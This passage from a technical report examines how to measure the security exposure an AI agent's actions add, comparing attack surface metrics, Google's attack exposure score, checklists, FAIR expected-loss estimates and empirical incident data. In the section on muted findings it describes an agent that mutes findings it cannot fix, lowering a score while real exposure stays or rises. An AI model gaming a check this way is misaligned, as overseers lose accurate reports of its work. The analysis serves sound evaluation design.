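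The three totals also do not combine into one. If an agent replaced Courier with Cyrus, the total for channels would rise by 1, but the totals for methods and data items would fall, the latter from 72.13 to 66.50. Manadhata and colleagues recommend deciding which total matters most in the situation. Someone would choose Courier if they were worried about open ports, or Cyrus if they were worried about the safety of email files.

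### Google's attack exposure score

Cloud scanners read settings through the cloud provider's interfaces, so they can inspect a company's entire account without installing software on each machine. According to Google Cloud, typical checks for Amazon's cloud include whether a database allows public access and whether the main account requires a second login step.

Google's scanner, Security Command Center, also combines the findings into possible attacks. As Google Cloud's *Attack exposure scores and attack paths* explains, it builds a model of the customer's cloud and has a simulated attacker try to reach the resources the customer considers valuable. A resource's score is roughly:

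attack exposure score = share of simulated attacks that succeed × priority

The customer sets the priority to high (10), medium (5) or low (1), so the score runs from 0 to 10.

Suppose the share of successful attacks on a database rises from 0.12 to 0.47 after an agent's action. We borrow these figures from Singhal and Ou's model of the new firewall rule purely for illustration, and Google's simulations would probably give different ones. The effect on the score depends on the database's priority:

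| Priority | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (10) | 1.2 | 4.7 | +3.5 |
| Medium (5) | 0.6 | 2.35 | +1.75 |
| Low (1) | 0.12 | 0.47 | +0.35 |

It makes sense for the score to depend on priority, since a break-in at an important database does more harm. But until someone sets the priorities, Google treats every resource it scores as low priority, except those in which a separate service has found sensitive data. An agent that exposes a company's most important database might add only 0.35 to the score if nobody has set that database's priority.

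Priorities can also change by accident. A customer can assign them by label, for example by making every database labeled "customer-data" high priority. If an agent changes a database's label while tidying up, the database may drop to a lower priority or lose its score, even though attackers can reach it as easily as before.

### Judging one action by the score

Google designed the score to help security teams decide what to fix first, and several of its features make it a poor measure of a single action's effect.

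The simulations run about every six hours, and changing a resource doesn't trigger a new one. If an agent opens a port for ten minutes at a random time, a simulation has roughly a 3% chance of capturing it (10 minutes out of 360). A change that lasts until the next simulation will appear in the next score, but so will any other changes made since the last one. Google Cloud's notification service can't send an alert when a score changes, so someone has to check.

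Every simulated attack starts from the public internet, so the score doesn't count how the agent's firewall rule helps a dishonest employee at a workstation. It may also miss the new path for outsiders who get in through a malicious page, because the model probably doesn't include the workstations if they are ordinary office computers outside Google's cloud.

A score of zero means only that the latest simulations found no attack path, so one may still exist. The simulations Google runs exclude insiders, undiscovered flaws, other companies' infrastructure, and known flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

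A database that an agent has just created has no score until the next simulation, and it never gets one if the customer hasn't marked it as valuable. A program that treated missing scores as zeros would report no increase in exposure, even if the new database were open to everyone.

### Muted findings

A security team can mute a finding, for example because it has decided to accept the risk. The simulations then leave that finding out. This helps a team that wants a list of what is left to fix, but it means the score can fall while the system stays the same.

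In the example network, every path to the database ends with the MySQL flaw. If that flaw is the database's only weakness, muting it stops the simulated attacker from completing any of those paths and lowers the score from 4.7 to 0, even though a real attacker can still use all of them.

An agent with permission to mute findings could raise a system's exposure and still finish with a better score than it started with, which would be a serious weakness in a test of the agent's work. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because an instruction to "clear the open findings" could easily lead the agent to mute the ones it couldn't repair.

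Lynis has the same weakness. Boelen describes how administrators can turn off tests that are too strict for a particular machine, which changes that machine's index and makes it harder to compare with other machines. A fair comparison needs the same tests, priorities and software version in both scans, and should count any finding that someone muted between them. If a finding is a false alarm, the engineer can remove it from both scores.

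### A checklist against a path-based score

Suppose a company uses a checklist of 100 equally weighted checks. One of them requires that only the web server can connect to the database. The system passes 80 checks, including that one.

An agent now lets the workstations connect to the database, so the system fails the check. The agent also fixes four trivial settings, such as a missing legal notice on a login screen. The system passes 80 − 1 + 4 = 83 checks, so its score improves by three points. With the borrowed shares, the path-based score for a high-priority database rises from 1.2 to 4.7, where higher is worse. The four fixes don't affect this score because none of them blocks a path.

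Weighting the checks would help only if the weights were large enough. If the database check has weight w and each of the others has weight 1, the agent's work changes the total weight of passed checks by 4 − w, so the score falls only if w is more than 4. If the agent had fixed ten trivial settings instead, the score would fall only if w were more than 10. No fixed weight can guarantee that a grave failure outweighs any number of trivial fixes.

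Tracing attack paths can reveal that an ordinary-looking finding is important. *A better way to stay ahead of attacks* (Nydrén, 2023) describes a Google customer's account named "test" whose keys nobody was replacing regularly. An equal-weight checklist would have counted this as one failure among many. Google's simulation gave the finding a high score because the account had access to storage outside the test environment, so anyone who stole its keys could have reached real business data. The customer then removed the account's administrator privileges. Google published this example while launching the product, so it shows that a path-based score can identify such a risk, but not how often it does.

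Checklists have an advantage when the simulation lacks information. If the MySQL flaw has no known exploitation and Google's score stays at zero, the checklist still registers that the database accepts connections from more machines than it should. Some checks also cover protections that don't block an attacker's path, such as logs, which help staff notice an intruder. An engineer could reasonably use both, as long as a better checklist score can't cancel a warning from the simulation.

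### Ordinal and cardinal scales

The trouble with weights comes from treating a ranking as a measurement. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, because the runner in second place might be a tenth of a second or ten minutes behind the winner. On a cardinal scale, differences have a consistent size. Finishing times are cardinal, so it makes sense to subtract one from another.

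Measuring a change in exposure means subtracting the exposure before an action from the exposure after it, which requires a cardinal scale. Attack Surface Analyzer's severity labels are ordinal. According to *Authoring Analysis Rules*, a guide to the tool, they run from "none" through "information", "warning" and "error" to "fatal", and each change gets the most severe label of any rule that matches it. The labels rank an error above a warning, but they don't determine how many warnings an agent would have to remove to offset one new error.

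Giving the labels numbers doesn't solve the problem, because many sets of numbers preserve the same order. Manadhata and colleagues tested this on two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. They ranked the privileges with which code can run, from an ordinary user to a special "proftpd" account to root. They also ranked the access rights an attacker needs, from none to a user's login to root. They then tried different numbers while keeping both rankings fixed. Two of the results for the methods total were:

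| Values for privileges | Values for access rights | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7 | 1, 18, 35 | 349.7 | 444.6 |
| 3, 20, 37 | 1, 7, 13 | 1,785.3 | 1,672.1 |

If an agent replaces Wu-FTPD with ProFTPD, the attack surface shrinks by 94.9 with the first set of numbers and grows by 113.2 with the second. The servers are the same in both calculations, and root is the most powerful privilege in both sets. The sets differ only in how much more powerful root is than the other privileges, which Manadhata and colleagues acknowledge is a subjective choice.

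An action that only adds to the attack surface, such as opening a port without closing another, raises the total with any positive numbers, although the size of the increase depends on the numbers used. Cyrus has all of Courier's channels and one more, for example, so its channel total is always higher. If an agent opens one thing and closes another, whether the total rises or falls may also depend on the numbers.

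Google's score combines a cardinal scale with an ordinal one. The share of simulated attacks that succeed is cardinal, because 0.2 means twice as many successful attacks as 0.1. So for a database with a fixed priority, a two-point rise in the score means twice as many additional successes as a one-point rise. But the priorities are ordinal labels with numbers attached. Google doesn't know whether a company's high-priority database is worth twice as much as a medium-priority one or fifty times as much.

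This matters when someone compares actions on different resources. Suppose one agent raises the share for a high-priority database from 0.10 to 0.20, and another raises the share for a medium-priority database from 0.10 to 0.35. The scores rise by 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 and 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, so the second action looks worse. If Google had given medium priority a value of 3 instead of 5, the second increase would be 0.75, and the first action would look worse. To decide which action is actually worse, the databases' owner would have to estimate what it would lose if an attacker took over each one.

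## What the change would cost on average: FAIR and expected loss

Money gives an owner a common scale, which priority labels don't. The owner can compare expected losses, where an expected loss is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. FAIR is a widely used method for estimating expected loss. The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate, and changing one of them can change the result a hundredfold.

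### Annualized loss expectancy

In the basic calculation, an analyst multiplies the damage an event would do by the number of times a year it is likely to happen. For example, a $100,000 loss that happens once every ten years has an annualized loss expectancy of $10,000. The National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, included a section on "annual loss expectancy" in its *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974) and explained the method in its *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979).

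Under the 1979 guideline, analysts round both numbers to steps about ten times apart, because more accuracy rarely matters. A frequency can be once in 30 years, once in 3 years or once in 100 days. Today's textbook version, as in *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, also splits the damage into the asset's value and an "exposure factor", the share of that value an incident would destroy. This report uses "exposure" in a different sense. In *Security ROI*, Schneier (2008) calls the method classic and explains that a company can use the result to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk.

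Soo Hoo, in *How Much Is Enough*, objects that a single number can't distinguish frequent small losses from rare catastrophic ones. Suppose one agent's action adds 70 losses a year of $5,000 each, and another's adds a 0.35% yearly chance of losing $100 million. Both add $350,000 a year to the expected loss, but only the second could bankrupt the company.

### How FAIR breaks down a loss

The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) divides risk into how often losses happen and how large they are. The first part is the loss event frequency:

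loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

A threat event is an action that may cause a loss, such as an attempted break-in. Susceptibility is the chance that a threat event causes a loss. Earlier versions of FAIR called it "vulnerability", a word most security people use for a flaw. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Standards Update* describes the name change.

An analyst can break down both factors further. Threat event frequency depends on how often attackers come into contact with the asset and how likely they are to act when they do. Susceptibility is the chance that an attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defenses. Both are placed on a percentile scale of all attackers. Suppose the attackers fall between the 50th and 75th percentiles, and the defenses stop everyone below some point between the 70th and 90th. If all values within each range are equally likely,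 attackers succeed 2.5% of the time. These percentiles are hard to observe, but FAIR doesn't require them. The Open Group, a consortium that publishes a standard for FAIR analysis, advises analysts to use the simplest breakdown for which they have good data.

The size of a loss also has two parts. Primary losses come directly from the event, such as the cost of investigating it or of work that stops. Secondary losses come from other people's reactions, for example when customers leave or a regulator imposes a fine. They don't always occur, so the average loss per event is:

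average loss = primary loss + chance of a secondary loss × size of the secondary loss

If taking over a database causes $800,000 of primary loss and has a 60% chance of causing another $2 million, the average loss is $800,000 + 0.6 × $2,000,000 = $2 million.

### The agent's firewall rule in dollars

In Singhal and Ou's model, the agent's firewall rule added 0.35 to the database's compromise probability. Two more inputs turn that into money, and both are invented here. Suppose the company faces 0.5 serious attacks a year, or one every two years on average, and that losing control of the database costs $2 million. The added expected loss is:

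0.5 × 0.35 × $2,000,000 = $350,000 a year

If the agent removes the rule after three days, the expected loss from the change is $350,000 × 3/365, or about $2,900. That is equivalent to about a 1 in 700 chance of losing $2 million. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the access was worth.

The attack rate is probably the hardest input to pin down. The table keeps the other two fixed and changes only that one.

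| Serious attacks a year | Added loss per year | Added loss over three days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (one in 50 years) | $14,000 | $115 |
| 0.5 (one in two years) | $350,000 | $2,900 |
| 2 | $1,400,000 | $11,500 |

A small company with little worth stealing might be in the first row and a well-known bank in the last. The expected loss from the same firewall rule, open for the same three days, would then be a hundred times larger for the bank.

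Expected loss can also measure how much of the exposure was unnecessary. In the earlier variant with 20 employees, the agent opened the database to all 20 workstations when the task required only one. With the same invented inputs, the expected loss over three days is about $180 from the necessary connection and about $2,100 from the other 19 together.

The 1979 guideline would round the expected frequency of losses from once in 17 years to "once in 30 years" without the rule, and from once in 4.3 years to "once in 3 years" with it. It would also round the damage to $1 million, and its table then gives expected losses of $30,000 and $300,000 a year, an increase of $270,000. That is close to $350,000, but partly by luck. If another action raised the compromise probability from 0.47 to 0.60, the expected loss would rise by $130,000 a year, but the guideline would show no change because the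 frequency would still round to "once in 3 years".

### Reading the graph's probability as a chance per attack

The calculation assumes that the new rule adds 0.35 to each serious attack's chance of success, which the attack graph doesn't establish. This assumption fits Wang and colleagues' interpretation of a compromise probability as the fraction of attackers who get that far. But it requires every serious attacker to be willing to try everything in the graph, including the Apache flaw and the malicious web page. An attacker who only breaks into web servers gains nothing from the new rule. If half the attackers are like that, the added loss is half as large.

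The result also depends on the time period each probability covers. The largest contribution to the 0.35 comes from an administrator's estimate of a 0.8 probability that an employee will visit a malicious site. If the administrator meant 0.8 per attack, the calculation works. If the administrator meant 0.8 per year, the chance of a visit within three days is about 1.3%, regardless of the assumed attack rate. With that chance, the earlier formula, 0.432m, gives an added loss of about $11,000 instead of $2,900. An engineer should therefore ask for the period along with the probability.

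FAIR analysts could also put the firewall rule in a different part of the model. The Open Group classes firewall filters as controls on how often attackers come into contact with an asset, not on whether they succeed. Under that classification, the rule raises the number of attackers able to attack the database from 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year to 0.5 × 0.776 = 0.388. Multiplying each by the 0.6 chance that the MySQL exploit works gives 0.06 and 0.233 losses a year, the same as before. Multiplying 0.388 by the graph's 0.47 would be a mistake, because it would count the difficulty of reaching the database twice.

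At high attack rates, the yearly figure is probably too high, because a company that lost its database in March would presumably remove the rule before another attack in September. The three-day figure is based on attackers arriving at a steady rate and leaves out intruders who install a way back in before the agent removes the rule.

### Calibrated ranges and Monte Carlo simulation

Since nobody knows the attack rate exactly, FAIR analysts usually enter a range. The Open Group recommends calibrated ranges, meaning the estimator should be 90% sure that the range contains the true value. The estimator starts with an absurdly wide range, such as 10 to 300 feet for the wingspan of a Boeing 787, and narrows it.

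A thought experiment then tests the range. The estimator imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if the true value is within the range and winning $1,000 if a spinning wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An estimator who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it until they have no preference.

Multiplying ranges by hand is awkward, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values from each range many times. For the agent's firewall rule, one simulated year could work like this:

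1. Draw an attack rate from its range, and then a number of attacks for that year. It is often zero.
2. For each attack, draw whether it succeeds, with probability 0.12 without the rule or 0.47 with it.
3. For each success, draw a primary loss, whether there is a secondary loss and, if so, its size.
4. Add up the year's losses.

The change in expected loss is the difference between the average annual loss over thousands of simulated years with the rule and the average over thousands without it. The simulation also addresses Soo Hoo's objection by showing how losses vary from year to year. With an attack rate of 0.5, about 94% of simulated years without the rule have no loss, compared with 79% of those with it. The owner can also use the simulation to estimate how likely the company is to lose more than, say, $10 million in a year.

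Expected loss depends on the shape of each range as well as its ends. Suppose an estimator is 90% sure that the attack rate is between 0.02 and 2 a year, and uses a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values. The middle value is then 0.2 attacks a year, but the unlikely high rates raise the average to 0.53. The three-day loss is about $1,150 at the middle value and $3,100 at the average. Expected loss uses the average, so those high rates account for much of it.

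Simulating three-day windows directly is inefficient. Only about 14 of 10,000 would contain a loss caused by the rule, so the estimate would vary noticeably from run to run. It is better to simulate whole years with and without the rule, using the same random draws for both, and scale the results down to three days.

The Open Group's method treats the different forms of loss as independent. This doesn't affect the average total loss, which is the sum of the individual averages whether or not the losses are related. But a severe breach may bring high legal costs and lost customers together, in which case the simulation will understate the chance of a very large total.

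### Data on how often incidents happen

The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) is one of the most detailed public sources. Using a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents, it estimates that a typical organization's annual chance of at least one significant incident rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. The latest sector estimates range from 4.1% for entertainment to 11.2% for manufacturing.

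These estimates are deliberately high. Nobody knows how many organizations exist worldwide, so the researchers divided by the number in their own database, which leaves out any that have never had a recorded incident. But many incidents never become public, which lowers the estimates.

The 9.3% figure is based on incidents that happened, so using it as the attack rate in the calculation above would apply the chance of success twice. An analyst could instead use it to estimate the attack rate. A 9.3% yearly chance corresponds to about 0.1 incidents a year, which implies 0.8 attacks a year if 12% succeed and 0.2 if 47% do. The invented 0.5 lies between these rates, but this is weak support for it because the 9.3% covers everything from ransomware to stolen equipment across a whole organization, while the calculation concerns attacks on one database. A company's own security logs may be a better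 guide to the attack rate.

### Data on loss sizes, and why averages mislead

The median loss among incidents in the Cyentia Institute's data from 2015 to 2024 was $603,000. The mean was $14 million, about 23 times as high. One incident in twenty cost more than $32 million.

A small invented distribution shows how this happens. Suppose 100 incidents have these costs:

| Number of incidents | Cost of each | Total |
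|---|---|---|
| 90 | $200,000 | $18 million |
| 9 | $2 million | $18 million |
| 1 | $164 million | $164 million |

The losses from the 100 incidents total $200 million, so the mean is $2 million, but the median is only $200,000. One incident accounts for 82% of the total, and without it the mean would be about $364,000. A company that saw only 20 of the incidents, chosen at random, would have an 80% chance of missing the largest one, and would probably estimate the mean far too low.

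Insurance claims show the same skew. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), only 66 of 8,936 claims (0.7%) from companies with less than $2 billion in revenue reached $5 million. Of the 235 claims from larger companies, 56 (24%) did.

The expected-loss calculation needs the mean, and the available means differ widely. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average breach at $4.99 million, a record and 12% more than the year before. According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the research covered 602 organizations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. With 0.5 attacks a year and an added probability of 0.35, the choice of loss figure has this effect:

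| Loss per successful attack | Added loss over three days |
|---|---|
| $603,000 (Cyentia Institute's median) | $870 |
| $2 million (invented) | $2,900 |
| $4.99 million (IBM's mean) | $7,200 |
| $14 million (Cyentia Institute's mean) | $20,000 |

The first row uses a typical loss where the formula needs the average loss. Its result is less than a twentieth of the correct figure from the same data.

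Company size explains some of the variation. For organizations with less than $100 million in revenue, Cyentia Institute reports a median loss of $357,000 and a 95th percentile of $9.1 million. It doesn't report a mean, but a log-normal distribution with that median and 95th percentile has a mean of about $2.5 million. The invented $2 million is therefore reasonable for small companies but probably much too low for large ones, whose 95th percentile is $266 million.

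Losses also depend on the kind of incident. On Cyentia Institute's trend line, the median loss from accidental disclosures and insider misuse was $6,900 by the end of 2024, although one in ten of these incidents cost more than $1.6 million. The median for system intrusions was $1.3 million. An agent that publishes screenshots by mistake, as in Glow's cases, therefore needs a different loss estimate from one that opens a path to a database.

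All these figures depend on who collects them. Most incidents in Cyentia Institute's database have no recorded loss, and those that do usually include only direct costs such as legal settlements. The record is also more complete for large incidents than for small ones. When the researchers looked instead at incidents that a news-monitoring service had found in 2024, the median loss was $28.5 million, probably because small losses rarely make the news. The median also depends on how the years are combined, since it is $603,000 over the ten years together but $2.9 million at the 2024 end of the fitted trend.

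### The case for FAIR and the charge of guesswork

FAIR's supporters argue that writing down each input separately makes it easier to check, without claiming that the inputs are certain. The Open Group requires analysts to record their main assumptions and the source of each estimate. A manager who thinks 0.5 attacks a year is too high can replace that number and leave the rest alone. A "medium" rating gives the manager no such number to correct. Soo Hoo adds that a company always ends up with some policy, even if it is to do nothing, and that this policy contains hidden judgments about the same quantities.

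Critics reply that FAIR presents guesses as data. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on FAIR* (2007) works through an example from an early FAIR paper, in which a bank executive keeps a password on a note stuck to a monitor and the cleaning staff might misuse it. The paper rates the frequency of such misuse as low and the cleaners' capability as medium, without evidence for either. TaoSecurity counts five such guesses and asks how arbitrary inputs can produce a non-arbitrary output. According to *Modelling cyber risk*, banks' risk managers have had the same argument, with detractors calling the results guesswork.

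The early paper answered that good data didn't exist, so analysts needed another approach. The FAIR Institute now answers that the model doesn't require expert opinion, and that analysts can use security logs or industry data where they have them. That is true, but the data helps only if it fits the question, and industry data rarely concerns one firewall rule on one database, as the incident figures show.

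TaoSecurity also asks whether dividing a problem into smaller guesses makes the answer more accurate. It does only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The Open Group illustrates this with the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. Someone who knows the plays might estimate 20 to 40. Someone who doesn't could multiply 10 to 30 productive years by one to three plays a year and get 10 to 90. The second range reflects that person's uncertainty and still contains the answer, but the breakdown didn't supply the missing knowledge. A FAIR estimate for an agent's action should likewise be very wide when its author knows little about the attackers, so a range of $115 to $11,500 is a better result than a single figure of $2,877.

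The objection is weakest when someone compares two actions on the same database, because the attack rate and the size of the loss multiply both results equally. If one action adds 0.35 to the compromise probability and another adds 0.07, the first adds five times as much expected loss whether attackers come twice a year or once in 50 years. The comparison still depends on the attack graph's probabilities, but not on the other two uncertain inputs. Those inputs matter again when the owner needs a dollar figure or compares databases of different value.

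### Attackers who respond to exposure

The calculation also holds the attack rate fixed while the agent changes the system. But attackers look for easy targets, so making a system easier to attack may attract more of them.

FAIR has a place for this in its probability of action, the chance that an attacker who has come into contact with an asset will do something. The Open Group explains that it rises with the value the attacker sees in the asset, and falls with the apparent effort and the risk of getting caught. An analyst can therefore use a different attack rate before and after the action:

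added loss = (new attack rate × new probability − old attack rate × old probability) × loss

If the agent's rule doubled the attack rate from 0.5 to 1, the added loss would be (1 × 0.466 − 0.5 × 0.12) × $2,000,000, or about $810,000 a year instead of $350,000.

That doubling is unlikely for this particular rule, because outsiders can't see a connection between the workstations and the database until they are inside. It is much more plausible for a database opened to the whole internet, which attackers can find by scanning. FAIR lets the analyst include the attackers' response but doesn't predict it, so someone still has to estimate how many more attackers will come.

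### Updating the inputs and filling them in automatically

Bayesian methods revise an estimate as evidence arrives. Suppose the company starts with an estimate of 0.5 attacks a year and gives it the same weight as two years of observation with one attack. It then goes three years without a serious attack. The combined record is one attack in five years, so the estimate falls to 0.2 attacks a year and the three-day cost of the agent's rule falls from $2,900 to about $1,150. This revision is valid only if the company would have noticed an attack during those three years.

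Researchers have built this kind of reasoning into FAIR. *A system to calculate Cyber Value-at-Risk* (Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 extension by Wang and others that uses Bayesian networks and allows different loss distributions. The extension also uses game theory to model how attackers and defenders interact, which is directly relevant to the problem of attackers who respond. Erola and colleagues object that it doesn't fully represent how a company's assets, controls and threats depend on one another.

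Their own system links those elements and runs Monte Carlo simulations to produce a distribution of losses. They tested it on an organization that had suffered a serious incident and report that its predictions were representative of the actual loss. One case is weak evidence for a probability model, because a wide enough distribution will include almost any outcome.

Other researchers have tried to make the inputs easier to supply. Franco, Mullick and Jha (2024), in *QBER*, argue that FAIR demands too much training, data and effort for many companies. Companies give their system basic facts such as revenue, sector and country, and it can fill gaps from public sources, industry reports and market averages. Their employer, Zeron, uses the system in commercial products.

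Sector averages may help a company estimate its overall risk, but they stay the same when an agent changes a firewall rule. If the probability of a successful attack came from such an average, the risk estimate would be identical before and after the action. The estimate can capture the change only if it uses an input that reflects the company's actual configuration, such as an attack graph or a fresh scan.

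A language model could estimate attack rates and loss sizes in place of a human expert, but a fluent explanation wouldn't make its estimates reliable. An analyst can test the model the same way as an expert, by collecting many of its 90% ranges for quantities that can later be checked and counting how many contain the true value. If only 60 in 100 do, the ranges are too narrow.

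## Whether measured exposure predicts real incidents

An exposure measure can be right in three ways. It ranks systems correctly if those with higher scores have more incidents. It is calibrated if its probabilities match observed rates, so that attackers take over about 12 in every 100 databases with a compromise probability of 0.12. It is causal if the actions that raise a system's score also make incidents on that system more likely.

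Judging an agent's action requires a causal measure, and a score can rank companies well and be well calibrated without being causal. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of studies of real organizations, reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue best predicted whether a company would make a cyber insurance claim. A score based only on revenue could therefore rank companies well and, with enough data, give accurate probabilities, but it wouldn't change if an agent opened every port the company has.

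### How security can look harmful

*The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls* (Agrafiotis, Creese and colleagues, 2017) found little scientific evidence of clear ways to measure how well security controls work. *SoK* (Woods and Böhme, 2021), a review of research on cyber losses, explains part of the difficulty with a causal model in which incidents depend on factors that nobody can observe directly, such as how secure a company is and how much attackers threaten it. Researchers have to infer each factor from visible signs. They might infer a company's security, for example, from how quickly it installs updates.

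A study that leaves out threat or exposure can find the opposite of security's true effect. Woods and Böhme show how simple statistical comparisons can associate more security spending, or more updates, with more break-ins. This could happen if the most attractive targets spend the most on security and still suffer the most attacks. When studies account for threat and exposure, security helps explain who gets compromised, especially if the studies combine several indicators of security. Even so, Woods and Böhme concluded that the evidence could not yet show which interventions reduce harm.

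A national survey in Israel also linked more precautions to more incidents. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed 993 companies that had reported which of 20 precautions they took and whether they had handled an attack in the past 12 months. Even after adjusting for size, industry and use of cloud services, they found that each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident. Companies often add precautions after an attack, and the survey didn't record when they had added them.

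To get around this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how many precautions a company takes but has no other connection with incidents. Theirs was whether the company had fully implemented a 2017 government security directive. Companies that had done so took 15.8 precautions on average, and 42% of them had incidents. The others took 14.7, and 49% had incidents. If the additional precautions explain the whole seven-point gap, each one lowers the chance of an incident by 7 ÷ 1.1, or about 6 percentage points. After adjusting for company size and other factors, the estimate is 4.7 points.

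The estimate is now in the hoped-for direction, but it is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from a 10-point reduction to a 1-point increase. Gandal and colleagues also estimate that six basic precautions together cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for large companies that use cloud services and sell online. The 95% range around that 38-point drop is even wider and also includes zero.

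The method also assumes that the directive affects incidents only through the listed precautions. A company that follows a 140-page security directive is probably careful in other ways too, so the calculation would overstate how much the precautions help. Gandal and colleagues instead expect it to understate their benefit, because some companies may have implemented the directive in response to an attack. They draw no conclusions about any single precaution, but an agent often changes only a single setting.

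### Attack surface as the strongest predictor

The 2024 review draws on more data, much of it from insurers. It covers 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, and extracts 128 variables that might explain why some organizations have more incidents than others. The studies' designs differed too much to compare their numbers directly, so the review identifies variables that repeatedly ranked near the top. Attack surface ranked first and patching speed second.

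The review counts both a company's size and its open ports as attack surface. That distinction matters here because an agent's routine work changes the ports but not the size. The evidence on the parts a company can change includes these results:

- The insurance broker Marsh found that companies using "hardening techniques" were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The next-best control in its study, tighter management of powerful accounts, scored 2.92.
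- The cyber insurer Coalition found that companies running software its maker no longer supports were 3.69 times more likely to make a claim.
- Coalition also found that companies with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim.

These figures are relative, so they can make the risk sound larger than it is. Another insurer, At-Bay, reported a claims frequency of 0.19% for companies running their own Microsoft Exchange email servers, compared with 0.07% for those using Google's email service. That is 2.7 times as high, but the difference is about one extra claim for every 830 companies.

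A study of shared web hosting seems to contradict the insurers. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues found that the number of internet addresses and domains a provider managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, such as phishing sites, on its network. Tens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

Size dominates the totals because a provider with a hundred times as many websites will usually have more phishing sites, however well it runs them. The security indicators explained about a tenth of the 29% of variation that size left unexplained. This doesn't mean that security hardly matters, because the share a setting explains also depends on how much the setting varies. If only one provider in a thousand leaves its customer database open, that setting will explain very little of the variation between providers, even if the consequences for that provider are disastrous.

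The insurers' results are hard to connect to a particular action. Marsh's 5.58 comes from a broad question about whether a company uses hardening techniques, so it doesn't apply to any one port or permission. Many of the other studies scan companies from outside, so they would miss the agent's firewall rule, which affects only connections inside the network.

*A Data-Driven View of Cyber Risk Structure*, from the security company Trend Micro, compares organizations facing similar levels of attack, which should reduce the problem that Woods and Böhme describe. Even when attack pressure was high, organizations with lower exposure had roughly 30% fewer months with damage than those with higher exposure. This is encouraging evidence that exposure scores can rank organizations, but the study compares different organizations instead of following one through a change.

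### From many companies to one setting

Two groups of companies that differ in one setting usually differ in other ways too. Any other difference that affects both the setting and the number of incidents is a confounder and distorts the comparison.

Suppose 1,000 companies either open a remote-login port to the internet or keep it closed. Half of them patch quickly and half slowly. The quick patchers mostly keep the port closed, because the same careful staff look after both. These invented figures show the incidents in one year:

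| | Port closed | Port open |
|---|---|---|
| Quick patchers | 9 of 450 (2%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Slow patchers | 10 of 100 (10%) | 48 of 400 (12%) |
| All companies | 19 of 550 (3.5%) | 50 of 450 (11.1%) |

Across all companies, the incident rate is 3.2 times as high where the port is open, a difference of 7.7 percentage points. Among companies that patch at the same speed, the difference is 2 points. The rest of the gap arises because companies with the port open tend to patch more slowly. If an agent opens the port at a company that patches quickly, staff will still patch quickly, so the risk rises from 2% to 4%. An engineer who used the overall comparison would overestimate the increase almost fourfold.

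The review cites a real example, a study by the incident-response company Arete and the Cyentia Institute. It found that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, and has no obvious effect on whether a company can restore its files after an attack. The more likely explanation is that companies with good security generally have both multi-factor authentication and better ways to recover.

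The review reports that the overall score from BitSight, a company that rates others' security, predicted incidents better than its individual indicators did. Composite scores like this may predict incidents partly because they identify companies with a competent IT department. If so, an agent that improves the score by fixing one setting gains only the benefit of that fix, because the department is no more competent than before.

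Even an average effect free of confounding might not apply to a particular company. Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of account compromise by 99%, but in Marsh's study of whole organizations, it had the weakest association of the eleven controls tested with fewer claims. It may protect the accounts that use it very well but do little for a company that leaves other accounts without it, or whose attackers get in another way. Similarly, the effect of opening a port depends on what is listening there and what an intruder could reach next.

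*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* argues that correlations are still a reliable guide when technical understanding supports them. That is reasonable for judging whether a change raises or lowers risk. Attackers can't connect to a closed port, and companies with fewer open ports do have fewer signs of compromise, so opening ports very probably increases risk. But the argument doesn't show how much risk opening one port adds at a particular company.

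### Predictions tested against attacks

Tests on paper tend to make security measures look better than they are. In a study described in the review, Such and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen known flaws against four imaginary companies. The flaws affected the companies in 137 cases, and the controls in the British government's Cyber Essentials scheme fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those. However, the study assumed that companies install patches on time, and it picked flaws at random, while real attackers choose which flaws to use.

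Live exercises are a harder test. In the one Sommestad and Sandström used to test MulVAL, the tool's predictions turned out worse than useless for ranking the machines:

| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Attackers took full control |
|---|---|---|
| Full control possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Full control impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

An engineer who protected only the machines in the first row would have concentrated on the safer group. But the attackers had only two days, so their failure to take over a machine doesn't prove that nobody could. They also used a single Windows flaw, which the scanner had missed, on 24 of the 40 machines they took over, so the 199 machines provide much less evidence than 199 independent cases would.

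When the researchers added the missing flaws and corrected MulVAL's assumption about the rights each attack gives, the tool predicted all 40 takeovers. That shows its reasoning can work with good data, but they made these corrections after learning which flaws the attackers had used, and an engineer checking an agent's action wouldn't know that.

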